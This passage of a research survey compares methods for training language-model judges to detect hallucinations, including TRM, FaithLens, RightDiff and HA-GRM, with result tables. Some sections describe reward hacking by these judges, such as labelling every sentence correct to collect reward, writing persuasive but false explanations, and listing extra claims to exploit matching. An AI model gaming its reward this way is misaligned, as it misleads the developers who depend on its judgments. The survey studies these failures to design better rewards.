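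| Judge | F1 on wrong sentences | Worst answer identified |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-supervised | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| Process-supervised | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| TRM without written reasons, fine-tuned only | 0.324 | 34.8% |
| TRM, fine-tuned only | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| TRM after reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

All of these scores are low. Flagging every sentence as wrong would give an F1 of 0.217, and with about four answers per question, picking at random would find the worst one about a quarter of the time. The outcome-supervised judge is at a disadvantage in the first column because it has to give every sentence of an answer the same score.

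The published F1 scores and accuracies imply that the final judge, TRM, caught about 30% of the wrong sentences, and that about 41% of its flags were right. For the process-supervised judge, the figures are about 26% and 43%. TRM therefore catches somewhat more errors, though it still misses most of them, and a slightly larger share of its flags are wrong.

The written reasons, which the judge learned by imitation, account for 0.015 of its 0.025 gain in F1 over the process-supervised judge. Reinforcement learning accounts for 0.006 and the faithfulness labels for 0.004. Reinforcement learning helped the judge catch about ten more of the 1,123 wrong sentences in the test set and identify the worst answer to about one more of the 214 questions. Gains this small could easily be due to chance.

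#### Why rewarding correctness alone did harm

Ma and colleagues' most informative result is that rewarding only the correctness labels left the judge worse than it was after fine-tuning, both at identifying the worst answer and at catching wrong sentences. Adding the faithfulness term brought it above the fine-tuned judge at identifying the worst answer, but not at catching wrong sentences. Only the version with the extra reward for wrong sentences beat the fine-tuned judge on both measures. In the other two runs, F1 on wrong sentences kept falling during training.

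This is largely because the annotators marked 87% of the sentences as correct. A judge that calls every sentence correct is right 87% of the time, so it earns most of the available reward without checking anything.

Suppose the seventh sentence of a ten-sentence answer is wrong. In one judgment, the judge labels all ten sentences correct. In another, it flags the seventh but also flags the third by mistake. Each judgment has nine correct labels, so a reward of one point per correct label gives both 9, although the judge found the error only in the second. If the judge also gained a point for catching a wrong sentence and lost a point for missing one, the first judgment would score 8 and the second 10.

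Under a reward for correctness alone, flagging a sentence increases the expected reward only if the sentence is more likely to be wrong than right. With the extra point and the penalty from the example, flagging increases it once the probability of an error exceeds one quarter. For well-calibrated probabilities, the threshold that gives the best F1 is lower still, at half of the F1 achieved, or about 0.17 here. The plain reward therefore trained the judge to flag too few sentences to maximize F1, the test's measure.

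GRPO's normalization cancels any change of scale within a group, so the bonus would have no effect if GRPO compared eight labels for one sentence using only the correctness reward. The bonus can matter only when that sentence's reward is combined with other rewards before normalization, as in the ten-sentence example.

Ma and colleagues offer a second explanation. The path from faithfulness to correctness is usually short, so reinforcement learning has few new ways of reasoning to discover and may instead strengthen bad reasoning that happens to end in the right label. This may contribute, but the imbalance was probably the larger problem, because the bonus reversed the decline without lengthening the path.

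#### Results as a reward for a generator

Ma and colleagues then used TRM to train a 32-billion-parameter generator. A judge that scores only correctness can favor short, uninformative answers, so they also used a preference model to compare each new answer with one that TRM had rated fully correct. They gave this comparison twice the weight of TRM's score.

In testing, the generator answered 94 difficult Tencent questions and 100 questions from CRUD, a public Chinese dataset. GPT-4.1 checked every sentence. For the Tencent questions, GPT-4.1 also received examples of wrong answers with the mistakes pointed out.

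| Reward used in training | Tencent: fully correct answers | Tencent: mean share of correct sentences | CRUD: fully correct answers | CRUD: mean share of correct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 48 of 94 | 88.8% | 66 of 100 | 90.8% |
| Preference model | 53 | 86.7% | 76 | 91.8% |
| TRM | 50 | 88.8% | 84 | 89.5% |
| Both | 59 | 91.6% | 86 | 94.9% |

The combination worked best on every measure. GPT-4.1 also rated its answers more useful than the original generator's on 43 Tencent questions and less useful on 20.

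TRM alone barely changed the Tencent scores. On CRUD, it produced 18 more fully correct answers, but the average share of correct sentences fell. Among CRUD answers with at least one error, that share dropped from about 73% to 34%. Shorter answers could explain this drop, since one false sentence makes up half of a two-sentence answer but only a tenth of a ten-sentence one.

The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from judging sentence by sentence. Ma and colleagues didn't train a generator with the outcome-supervised or process-supervised judge, so a coarser judge combined with the same preference model might have done as well.

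### FaithLens: an explanation that helps a weaker model

TRM needed a person to look up the facts behind every sentence. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids new human labels by testing whether an explanation is useful to a reader. Its judge receives a document and one claim, reasons privately, writes an explanation for the user, and then answers whether the document supports the claim.

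The reader is a weaker model, an untrained Llama with 8 billion parameters. It receives the document, the claim and the judge's explanation, and gives its own verdict. The judge's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + R_{\text{explanation}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Each term is 0 or 1, and the explanation earns its point if the reader reaches the right label.

Suppose the judge writes seven judgments in the right format. Four have the right verdict and an explanation that leads the reader to it, so they earn 3 each. One has the right verdict but an explanation that misleads the reader, so it earns 2. Two have the wrong verdict and persuade the reader of it, so they earn 1 each. The advantages are +0.81, −0.32 and −1.46 respectively. Without the explanation term, all five judgments with the right verdict would have an advantage of +0.63. The term makes GRPO discourage the judgment with the misleading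 explanation, even though its verdict is right.

#### Filtering the training examples

Before reinforcement learning, the judge learned from examples by DeepSeek-V3.2, a large reasoning model. It wrote reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for 35,554 document–claim pairs from public datasets. Si and colleagues then applied three filters:

| Filter | Keeps an example if | Examples removed |
|---|---|---|
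| Label | DeepSeek's verdict matches the dataset's label | 14,258 |
| Explanation | Adding the explanation makes the untrained Llama more confident in the right label | 4,363 |
| Diversity | Showing the example to Llama makes it more confident in the right label on at least half of ten varied test cases | 5,004 |

This left 11,929 examples. The label filter alone removed 40% of the data, which is a lot for a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of the removed examples probably had wrong labels, but others may have been hard cases. Si and colleagues recognize that such a filter can leave too many easy examples, and designed the diversity filter partly to counter this.

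All three filters helped. The final judge's average F1 was 86.4, compared with 83.5 without the label filter, 85.0 without the diversity filter and 85.8 without the explanation filter. These are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

#### Results on twelve tasks

Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on 12 datasets that cover summaries, answers from retrieved documents, dialogue and claims that require evidence from several articles. FaithLens had the highest average, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at 86.1. DeepSeek-V3.2, which generated FaithLens's training examples, reached 84.4, and OpenAI's o3 reached 82.1. The best earlier specialized judge, MiniCheck, scored 80.7. Judging 1,200 cases cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

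FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much. If the accuracy tests also used about 1,200 cases, the 0.3-point gap is about four cases. GPT-5.2 did better on RAGTruth, scoring 89.2 to FaithLens's 86.8.

The large models also received no examples of how the datasets are labeled. When Si and colleagues added examples to the prompt, GPT-4o's average rose from 76.1 to 82.5 and o1's from 76.8 to 85.1. They report no such test for GPT-5.2. As with span detection, part of a trained judge's advantage comes from having learned the labeling conventions.

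#### What the explanation reward added

The table separates the stages of training. GPT-4.1 provided the explanation scores by grading readability, helpfulness and informativeness.

| Version of the judge | Average F1 | F1 on RAGTruth | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama, 8B | 56.3 | 52.0 | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the filtered examples | 82.6 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without the explanation reward | 85.7 | 90.2 | 84.7 |
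| Reinforcement learning with it (FaithLens) | 86.4 | 86.8 | 90.4 |

The explanation reward mainly improved the explanations. Reinforcement learning raised F1 by 3.8 points with this reward and by 3.1 points without it. Adding the reward raised F1 on seven tasks, most clearly on the two sets of dialogue summaries, where the gains were about five points, but lowered it on four, including RAGTruth.

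Even the small average gain depended on the choice of reader. When Si and colleagues used a similarly sized Qwen model as the reader, average F1 was 85.3, below the 85.7 without any explanation reward. They suggest that the reader should come from the same model family as the judge, because models differ in style and in how they respond to instructions. The simpler conclusion is that the experiment doesn't establish that the explanation reward improves verdicts.

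The gain in explanation quality is larger and more consistent. A second grader, GPT-5-mini, also gave FaithLens an average of 90.4. Three students compared explanations from FaithLens and GPT-4o on 120 cases. They found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, but GPT-4o's slightly more readable.

None of these tests directly measured whether the explanation was true. GPT-4.1 graded explanations only when the verdict was right, and it graded them on how clear, useful and detailed they were. An explanation that cites a passage incorrectly could still score highly for clarity and detail.

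#### Can an explanation earn the reward by stating the label?

An explanation could earn the reward by stating the verdict without giving reasons. The reader model is prompted to consult the explanation, which may contain the verdict, and "The document does not support this claim" could be enough to make a weak model answer "No". The published examples of FaithLens's explanations give reasons but also end by stating that the claim is not fully supported.

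If the reader always followed the stated verdict, the explanation reward would duplicate the verdict reward. Every right judgment would earn 3 and every wrong one 1, and after normalization the advantages would be the same as without the explanation term.

The term evidently had an effect, since the explanation scores rose by almost six points. A likely reason is that the reader doesn't always follow a bare verdict. It also receives the document, which runs to about 3,500 words in one example, and may reach its own mistaken conclusion. Specific evidence is probably more persuasive. The reward also discourages explanations that contradict the verdict.

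But a sentence can persuade a weak reader without being true. For example, the false claim that the ultrasound passage never mentions week 20 would still lead a trusting reader to the correct label and earn the point.

A weak reader may accept a verdict with no explanation, but using a stronger reader doesn't solve the problem. When Si and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the reader, the explanation score fell from 90.4 to 86.5. They think the model could ignore a bad explanation and find the right label by itself, so bad explanations earned the reward too.

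A direct test would replace each explanation with its verdict alone and count how often the reader still gets the label right. Si and colleagues don't report such a test. Removing the sentences that state the verdict from each explanation before the reader sees it would make it harder to earn the reward just by stating the verdict, although the remaining wording could still reveal it.

The judge also writes its explanation after reasoning, so the explanation can differ from the actual reasoning. When Si and colleagues removed the private reasoning from the fine-tuning examples and kept the explanations, the fine-tuned judge's F1 fell from 82.6 to 75.8. Removing the explanations and keeping the reasoning lowered it only to 81.2. The judge finds errors mostly through its private reasoning, which the explanation reward doesn't examine.

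RLSeek, the span-marking judge from Huang, Wen and colleagues, addresses the reasoning itself by requiring the judge to quote the source at each checking step. Quotations are easier to check than free explanations because a program can search the source for the exact words. In the ultrasound example, having to quote the passage's recommendations would make it harder for a judge to claim that week 20 was missing. A real quotation can still be irrelevant, so the search checks only part of the argument.

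### RightDiff: the differences that should decide

Another option is to compare the judge's reasons with a list of good ones. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a pairwise judge. Two answers usually differ in many ways, such as length, layout and accuracy, and only some of these should affect the choice. The judge first lists the differences and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material ones into criteria, compares the answers on each criterion, and picks a winner. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for a specific length or format.

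#### Building the reference lists

Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, wrote the reference judgments for about 109,000 preference pairs in separate steps. It listed the differences between the two answers, with exact quotations from both, and then wrote criteria without access to the answers. Chen and colleagues withheld the answers because a model that can see both may choose one first and then write criteria that favor it. They discarded judgments that disagreed with the dataset's preference label or contained quotations that a search couldn't find in the answers.

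The reference list for each pair consists of the material differences and their criteria. A model generates these reasons, so the preference label can confirm which response is better but not whether the reasons are the right ones.

#### The reward

During reinforcement learning, a smaller model compares the judge's claims with the reference list. It scores each match from 0 to 1 and gives no credit for a claim that isn't true of the answers. The reward is the verdict score multiplied by the average match over the $K$ reference items:

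$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score for matching the judge's claim $i$ with reference item $j$. Each claim can match only one item, so a vague remark such as "the first answer is more accurate" can't match every item on the list. If the judge makes more claims than there are reference items, only the first $K$ count, so adding more guesses after those doesn't increase the reward.

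TRM and FaithLens add their rewards, which has a different effect from multiplying them. Suppose there are four reference items. One judgment picks the right winner and fully matches three items, another picks the right winner but matches none, and a third picks the wrong winner but fully matches three. Adding the two scores would give 1.75, 1 and 0.75, so the third judgment would earn nearly as much as the second. Multiplying them gives 0.75, 0 and 0.

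A judgment with the right verdict also gets 0 if its reason is good but missing from the reference list, so the method depends heavily on those lists being complete.

#### Results

Chen and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter judge with several versions of the reward. RM-Bench tests whether a judge prefers substance to style. The third column gives the rate of correct verdicts whose reasons do not match the reference list.

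| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict, wrong grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Verdict and reasons, added | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% |
| Multiplied, without the limit on claims | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8% |
| Multiplied, without one-to-one matching | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4% |
| Full method | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

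As with TRM, rewarding only the final verdict made the judge worse in some respects than it was after imitation training. Its RewardBench score rose slightly, but its RM-Bench score fell by 1.7 points and the rate of right verdicts reached for wrong reasons almost doubled. The two projects used different tasks and data, so the damage is less likely to be peculiar to one dataset. TRM's label imbalance can't explain RightDiff's result, since a pairwise judge has no label that is right 87% of the time. The more likely cause in RightDiff is that style and length often predicted the preferred answer.

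Without the limit on claims, the judge also exploited the matching by listing an average of 8.1 differences per pair, although its prompt allowed at most six. With the limit, the average was 3.3.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on pairs from HelpSteer3 where the human annotators had agreed. Rewarding only the verdict raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%, but the share of reference reasons that the judge found fell from 68.3% to 54.1%. With the full method, accuracy was 77.7% and the judge found 79.6% of the reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues had seen the same kind of decline when they trained a judge on verdicts alone.

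The scores for reasons are biased towards RightDiff, because they measure almost the same thing as its training reward. Qwen models also wrote both the training references and the HelpSteer3 ones, so a judge could score well partly by learning which points Qwen models tend to mention. The accuracy figures don't have this problem. On RM-Bench, the full method beat training with the reward for verdicts by 4.3 points, which is better evidence that rewarding reasons can improve verdicts.

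RightDiff's overall scores are less impressive. Chen and colleagues report that it beat every open reward model in their comparison, but they didn't include J1 or CE-RM. CE-RM is half the size and scored higher on both benchmarks. RightDiff's main contribution is the controlled comparison between rewards.

That comparison concerns preferences in general. The judge treats factual accuracy as the most important kind of criterion, but it has no source document, and Chen and colleagues don't report results for factual errors separately. It is still unclear whether the method would help a judge find unsupported claims.

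### When there are no reliable finer labels

All of these rewards use more information than a yes-or-no label provides. Ma and colleagues paid people to research and label individual sentences. RightDiff used a much larger model to write reference reasons and another model to match the judge's reasons to them. FaithLens needed no new labels, but its reward measures whether an explanation leads a reader to the correct label, which a false explanation can also do.

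Hallucination Self-Play had no reliable source of finer labels, so Yang, Liang and colleagues went back to rewarding only the yes-or-no verdict. The correct verdict is known without annotation because the generator writes its false answers on request. A finer reward based on the generator's span labels would have penalized the judge whenever it marked the real error but the generator had labeled a different span.

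## Does the finer reward make the judge more reliable?

A judge of factuality has to label which answers contain a hallucination and mark the hallucinated words. Developers need only the labels to filter out bad answers, but they need both to correct them. In the most direct test of whether a finer reward helps, Yu and colleagues in Huawei's HARPO project trained the same model with a reward for the label alone and with a reward that also depends on the marked words.

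### HA-GRM in four versions

Yu and colleagues call their judge the Hallucination-Aware Generative Reward Model (HA-GRM). They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters, on two of RAGTruth's three tasks, question answering and summarization. They used the third task, writing descriptions of businesses from structured records, only for testing. The training data also included pairs of creative-writing answers with the better one labeled.

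For each RAGTruth answer, the judge says whether it contains a hallucination and lists the unsupported passages. Its reward is

$$r_h = \begin{cases} 1 + \text{span-F1}(\hat{S}, S) & \text{if the format is valid and the label is right} \\ 1 & \text{if the format is valid but the label is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the format is invalid} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{S}$ is what the judge marked and $S$ is what people marked. For a pair of creative-writing answers, the judge earns 2 for picking the better one, 1 for picking the worse one in a valid format, and 0 for an invalid format.

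The table compares this judge with the untrained model, a version trained with SFT, and a version rewarded only for its label. All figures are percentages. The training-task column pools the published results for question answering and summarization.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1, all tasks | F1, training tasks | F1, held-out task | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.3 | 80.7 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 85.4 | 37.3 |
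| SFT | 81.0 | 56.2 | 66.4 | 68.2 | 65.1 | 44.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, label only | 82.7 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 67.8 | 83.7 | 44.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, label and spans | 85.9 | 71.6 | 78.1 | 68.7 | 83.9 | 50.4 |

(Yu and colleagues print the untrained model's precision as 60.9%, but its recall and F1 imply the 69.3% given here.)

### Better at locating errors, barely better at detecting them

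Adding spans to the reward raised span-F1 by 6 points but response-level F1 by only 0.7. The judge rewarded for spans gave about 20 fewer wrong verdicts on the 2,700 test answers than the label-only judge. It flagged 786 answers, 111 of them false alarms, while the label-only judge flagged about 828, 143 of them false alarms. But it also missed ten more of the answers that contained a hallucination. The sentence-level rewards in Ma and colleagues' TRM also added very little to error detection.

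The gain in locating errors is more convincing because it appears on every task. Span-F1 rose by 3.6 points on summaries, 4.9 on question answering and 8.0 on business descriptions. The judge had trained on only the first two, so it did more than memorize how annotators mark those kinds of text.

Part of the 6 points could still come from better detection. Every word that a judge marks in a clean answer counts against its span precision, so 32 fewer false alarms would raise span-F1 even if the judge marked the other answers as before. This probably also explains why the label-only judge locates errors 7 points better than the untrained model, even though its reward didn't depend on location. Yu and colleagues report span-F1 but not its precision and recall, so the two effects are hard to separate.

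#### The reward gives no credit for the label alone

In Yu and colleagues' formula, a correct "hallucinated" label raises the reward only if the words the judge marks overlap with the human-marked ones. If a judge correctly says that the ultrasound answer contains a hallucination but marks the wrong words, its span-F1 is 0 and its reward is 1, the same as if it had called the answer clean. The formula therefore differs from their description of the span term as an auxiliary reward on top of the label.

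When the label agrees with the list, the formula equals RL4HS's span-F1 reward plus one point for a valid format. This assumes that two empty lists count as a perfect match, as they do in RL4HS. Otherwise, a correct "clean" label would add nothing to the reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the extra point cancels out whenever every judgment in the group has a valid format.

The same reward should make the judge as cautious as it did in RL4HS. HA-GRM's results are consistent with this, since the span reward raised precision by 3.2 points and lowered recall by 1.1.

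This effect would be weaker if the reward gave one point for a correct label and then added the span-F1. With a typical span-F1 of 0.5, calling a clean answer clean would earn 2 points, and flagging a bad answer would earn 1.5 on average. Marking nothing would then have the higher expected reward only if the chance that the answer is clean exceeded 43%, instead of one third. Yu and colleagues didn't test such a reward, so their experiment may understate how much span labels can help detection.

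### Why supervised fine-tuning came last

The largest difference in the table is between SFT and reinforcement learning, at 11 to 12 points of response-level F1. Nearly all of it comes from the held-out task. On the two training tasks, the three trained judges score nearly the same (68.2, 67.8 and 68.7).

On business descriptions, the SFT judge's F1 fell to 65.1. Flagging every description would have given 78.3, because 64% of them contain a hallucination. The SFT judge flagged only 39%, the judge rewarded for spans flagged 54%, and the untrained model flagged about 64%, close to the true share. Only about one in five test answers for the two training tasks contains a hallucination, so training probably made the judges less likely to flag an answer. This effect was stronger with SFT than with reinforcement learning, but both reinforcement-learning judges also scored slightly below the untrained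 model on this task.

Yang and colleagues give a general reason to expect such a result. SFT pushes a model to reproduce everything in its training examples, which can hurt it on unfamiliar data, whereas reinforcement learning focuses on the model's own outputs that earn a reward. Their Hallucination Self-Play project shows a similar trade-off. They tested a 4-billion-parameter judge on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven fact-checking tasks, one of which is a relabeled part of RAGTruth. After SFT, the judge scored 93.5 on the RAGTruth part and an average of 81.4 on the other ten. Two rounds of reinforcement learning with a label-only reward lowered the RAGTruth score to 88.1 and raised the average on the others to 84.0. The reinforcement learning stage also used new synthetic data, so the training method may not be the only cause.

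In both projects, a label-only reward was enough to produce the better generalization. On business descriptions, HA-GRM scored 83.7 with the label-only reward and 83.9 with spans, so the finer reward contributed almost nothing to that generalization.

SFT also did best on question answering, one of the training tasks. Its response-level F1 was 70.5, compared with 67.8 for the judge rewarded for spans. This difference means little, because SFT found seven more hallucinations and raised one more false alarm. The difference in span-F1 was larger, with 61.3 for SFT and 53.6 for the other judge. This experiment favors SFT for developers who need to mark errors in answers similar to those in the training data.

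### Adding writing preferences

HA-GRM also has to judge creative writing. To test whether this hurts its performance, Yu and colleagues trained a second version on the hallucination data alone and compared the two on RAGTruth and on Auto-J, a set of answer pairs with human preferences.

| Training data | F1 on RAGTruth | Accuracy on Auto-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 57.2 |
| Hallucinations | 78.4 | 57.3 |
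| Hallucinations and writing | 78.1 | 59.9 |

Training on hallucinations did not improve preference judgments. Adding the writing pairs raised Auto-J accuracy by 2.6 points and lowered RAGTruth F1 by 0.3, a drop too small to interpret. The judge can evidently learn both tasks at once, but at 59.9% accuracy it is still a weak judge of preferences.

Yu and colleagues did not train a scalar reward model on the same data, so their results can't show whether a judge that writes out its assessment detects hallucinations better than one that outputs a single number.

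### A stronger supervised baseline

The SFT version of HA-GRM is a weak baseline, partly because it wasn't trained on one of the three test tasks. For their SOPO project, Dong and colleagues trained a better one, also a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, on all three tasks.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Response-level F1 | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.4 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 58.7 |
| GRPO with span reward | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.0 | 60.2 |
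| CAPO with span reward | 83.0 | 84.8 | 83.9 | 60.4 |
| SOPO | 88.0 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 63.3 |

The SFT judge is slightly better than GRPO and CAPO at deciding whether an answer contains a hallucination, and level with SOPO, the method that adds hints from a teacher. GRPO flagged about 110 fewer answers than SFT. Roughly half of the dropped flags had been false alarms and the rest had been correct, which again fits the span reward's incentive to be cautious. GRPO scored 1.5 points higher than SFT at marking the right words, and only SOPO beat SFT by more than 2 points.

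#### What the baselines learned from

The judges in this comparison may not have been trained on the same amount of data. Dong and colleagues split RAGTruth's training set in two. For the first 5,090 answers, they sampled several judgments with reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Flash and fine-tuned their model on the ones with the highest span-F1. Starting from that checkpoint, they trained separate models with GRPO, CAPO and SOPO on the other 10,000 answers.

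The paper doesn't state explicitly whether the SFT baseline is this checkpoint or a model fine-tuned on more data. If it is the checkpoint, reinforcement learning on 10,000 more labeled answers made the judge slightly better at locating errors but no better at detecting them. If the baseline was fine-tuned on all 15,090 answers, the comparison is fairer, but reinforcement learning still didn't improve detection.

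In either case, the SFT judge learned from a stronger model's reasoning as well as from human labels. That reasoning was filtered with the same span-F1 measure used as the reward for the other judges. Fine-grained labels can thus improve a judge without reinforcement learning, by selecting its training examples.

The quality of those examples matters a lot. The judge that Dong and colleagues fine-tuned on their teacher's explanations reached a response-level F1 of 79.1, well below the SFT baseline, and was also much worse at locating errors. The gap between these two SFT judges is larger than the gap between the SFT baseline and the GRPO judge.

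Dong and colleagues also tested SOPO, GRPO and CAPO on four benchmarks outside RAGTruth, but not the SFT baseline, so it is unclear whether their better SFT judge would also fail on an unfamiliar task, as HARPO's SFT judge did.

#### Results by task

Three projects have compared SFT with a span reward on RAGTruth. The table gives span-F1 for SFT first, then for the span reward. The largest model was trained with CAPO and the others with GRPO.

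| Project and model size | Summaries | Question answering | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 4B | 45.9 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 53.6 | 30.1 → 47.3 (held out) |
| Su and colleagues, 7B | 44.1 → 51.2 | 51.3 → 55.0 | 54.8 → 56.3 |
| Su and colleagues, 14B | 52.7 → 57.6 | 53.9 → 54.8 | 59.6 → 62.6 |
| Dong and colleagues, 4B | 52.3 → 53.2 | 59.5 → 59.3 | 60.5 → 64.0 |

Training with the span reward beats SFT in every comparison on summaries and business descriptions, though sometimes only slightly. On question answering, it does better than SFT in some comparisons and worse in others. The gains tend to be smaller where the SFT judge was already good, so some of the reported benefit of reinforcement learning reflects a weak baseline.

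#### Reasoning can cost more than the reward recovers

The judges trained by reinforcement learning also differ from many SFT judges in that they reason before answering. Su and colleagues found that this combination helped Qwen2.5-7B mark the right words. Yang and colleagues used the same base model and got the opposite result for detecting hallucinations, with response-level F1 averaged over the three tasks:

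| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| SFT on human span labels, no reasoning | 78.9 |
| SFT on its own reasoning | 67.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on RAGTruth | 70.1 |
| The same, then three rounds of self-play instead | 74.3 |

Reinforcement learning improved the reasoning judge by 2.7 points, but the judge that only listed the unsupported passages still scored almost 9 points higher. The reasoning examples used for training are a likely cause. To avoid using stronger models, Yang and colleagues sampled reasoning from the 7-billion-parameter model itself and kept the samples that covered every human-marked passage. The resulting judge found only 55% of the hallucinated business descriptions, while the judge without reasoning found 92%.

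The simple SFT judge also matches SOPO, the most elaborate one. Both average 78.9 over the three tasks, calculated in the same way. This shows that a judge can reach this level of detection without reasoning or reinforcement learning, but it isn't a test of the training methods because SOPO's model is smaller.

Yang and colleagues then gave the simple judge one round of self-play with a label-only reward, which raised its average from 78.9 to 80.5, mostly through better recall. Reinforcement learning can therefore help a judge that doesn't reason, and a label-only reward doesn't necessarily make a judge more cautious.

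### Small models that tag words

An encoder can also mark unsupported text, using much less compute. It reads the source, question and answer together and outputs the probability that each token in the answer is unsupported, without generating any text. Encoders of this kind are the closest to a scalar model in the research on RAGTruth, although they produce one number per token instead of one per answer.

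In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained two such taggers on all three RAGTruth tasks. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, an encoder that can process long documents, for six passes over the data on one graphics processor. Any run of neighboring pieces with a probability above 0.5 becomes a marked passage, and an answer with at least one such passage counts as hallucinated. The larger tagger has 396 million parameters, about a tenth as many as HA-GRM, and the taggers process 30 to 60 answers per second.

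The larger tagger scores 79.2 on response-level F1 and 58.9 on span-F1, compared with 78.1 and 50.4 for HA-GRM, which was not trained on business descriptions. Dong and colleagues' judges were trained on them, and the tagger is about 5 points behind those judges at detection and level with SFT at locating errors.

On question answering, its span-F1 of 64.4 is higher than every score in the table of SFT and span rewards, and slightly higher than SOPO's 63.9. On summaries it reaches only 44.6, with a recall of 35%, while SOPO reaches 55.7. Paying for a reasoning judge therefore gains a developer little when checking answers to questions, but more when checking summaries. Small differences between these scores shouldn't be taken seriously, because RAGTruth's published code has no span evaluation and Kovács and Recski wrote their own.

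#### The same data for taggers and generative models

*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs more cleanly. Its dataset covers answers that models write after calling a tool, such as a currency converter or a booking service. Some answers contradict the tool's output, some add unsupported details, and some offer to do things that no available tool can do. The researchers created most of the errors by editing the tool output or the answer, so they knew where each of those errors was. They then fine-tuned two sizes of ModernBERT and two small generative Qwen3.5 models on the same 37,135 examples.

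| Model | Detecting errors (F1) | Locating errors (span-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 94.6 | 65.5 |
| ModernBERT-large | 93.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 93.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 95.4 | 79.0 |

All four models detect errors about equally well, but the generative models are more than 10 points better at locating them. HA-GRM showed the same pattern. But here the generative models got their advantage from SFT alone, so a judge doesn't need a span reward to become good at locating errors.

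The large gap may not carry over to natural errors. On RAGTruth, where the errors come from real answers, the LettuceDetect tagger locates them about as well as a generative judge trained with SFT. Ivanov and colleagues also computed each model's span score only on answers where that model had identified the right type of error, so the scores cover slightly different sets of answers.

#### A tagger that points to the source

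Taggers normally mark hallucinations without explanation. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) presents one that also shows the relevant part of the source. The model hides each word of the answer in turn and searches the source for the word that best fits the gap. It marks the hidden word as hallucinated if even the best match is poor, and otherwise gives the matching word as evidence.

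On question answering, this method found 82.7% of the characters that people had marked, more than LettuceDetect's 62.1%, but its precision was only 40.9%. It did badly on contradictions. In a sample of its output that one of the researchers checked by hand, it missed 32 of the 41 words that conflicted with the source. If a source says "fifteen employees" and the answer says "twenty", either number fits the gap well, so the model treats the answer as a good match. In principle, a reasoning judge can compare the two numbers.

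Yamada and Arase also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a baseline, using one pass over the data. It scored a span-F1 of 39.8 on question answering, while HA-GRM's SFT version, half the size, reached 61.3. Because SFT baselines can differ this much, a claim that a method "beats SFT" is hard to interpret without knowing how the SFT was done.

### Single runs and a single dataset

Yu and colleagues report one result for each version of HA-GRM and no significance tests. Dong and colleagues' repeated tests give a rough idea of how large a difference must be to be distinguishable from chance. They ran each finished judge ten times and resampled the test answers to estimate the uncertainty. SOPO led GRPO by 3.9 points of span-F1 (95% interval 1.3 to 6.6) and 1.6 points of response-level F1 (95% interval 0.0 to 3.3). Differences of less than about 2.6 points in span-F1 or 1.6 in response-level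 F1 are therefore hard to tell from chance on this test set.

By this standard, HA-GRM's 6-point gain in locating errors is probably real, but its 0.7-point gain in detecting them could easily be due to chance. Dong and colleagues' own comparison of GRPO with SFT is inconclusive on both measures. Su and colleagues' 4.1-point gain over SFT, using GRPO with the 7-billion-parameter model, meets the standard, and their 2.9-point gain with the larger model barely meets it.

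Even a single judge's score varies by about this much between runs. GRPO's response-level F1 of 84.0 in Dong and colleagues' main results comes from one run, and its average over ten runs was 83.0. The SFT baseline has only one run. Retraining the judges would add more variation.

RAGTruth's labels are another source of doubt. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) uses RAGTruth++, a re-annotation of 408 test answers from question answering and summarization, and reports that the original annotators missed a substantial number of hallucinated passages. A judge that correctly marks a missed passage loses precision when tested against the original labels and loses reward when trained on them.

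This could change what HA-GRM's results mean, because its main advantage over larger models is precision. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, caught 98.7% of the hallucinated answers in Yu and colleagues' test, but only 45.0% of its flags matched the human labels. Some of its other flags may have been right. The 32 false alarms that the span reward removed may also include real errors that the annotators missed. Scoring the four versions of HA-GRM on RAGTruth++ would show how much of the higher precision comes from better judgment and how much comes from learning to overlook the same errors as the annotators.

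Learning from one dataset also limits where a judge is useful. Ivanov and colleagues used their own tool-based answers to test taggers and generative models fine-tuned on RAGTruth. These models located errors with a span-F1 of 32 to 44, while GPT-4o and two other general models with no special training reached 66 to 68. The best model trained on RAGTruth was better than the general ones at detecting errors, with an F1 of 72 compared with about 65. Marking the exact words, the skill a span reward improves most, therefore transferred worst. The models trained on RAGTruth had all learned by SFT, though, and HA-GRM's span reward improved marking on a task it hadn't trained on, so a judge trained with such a reward might transfer better.

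## Judging facts when no source document is given

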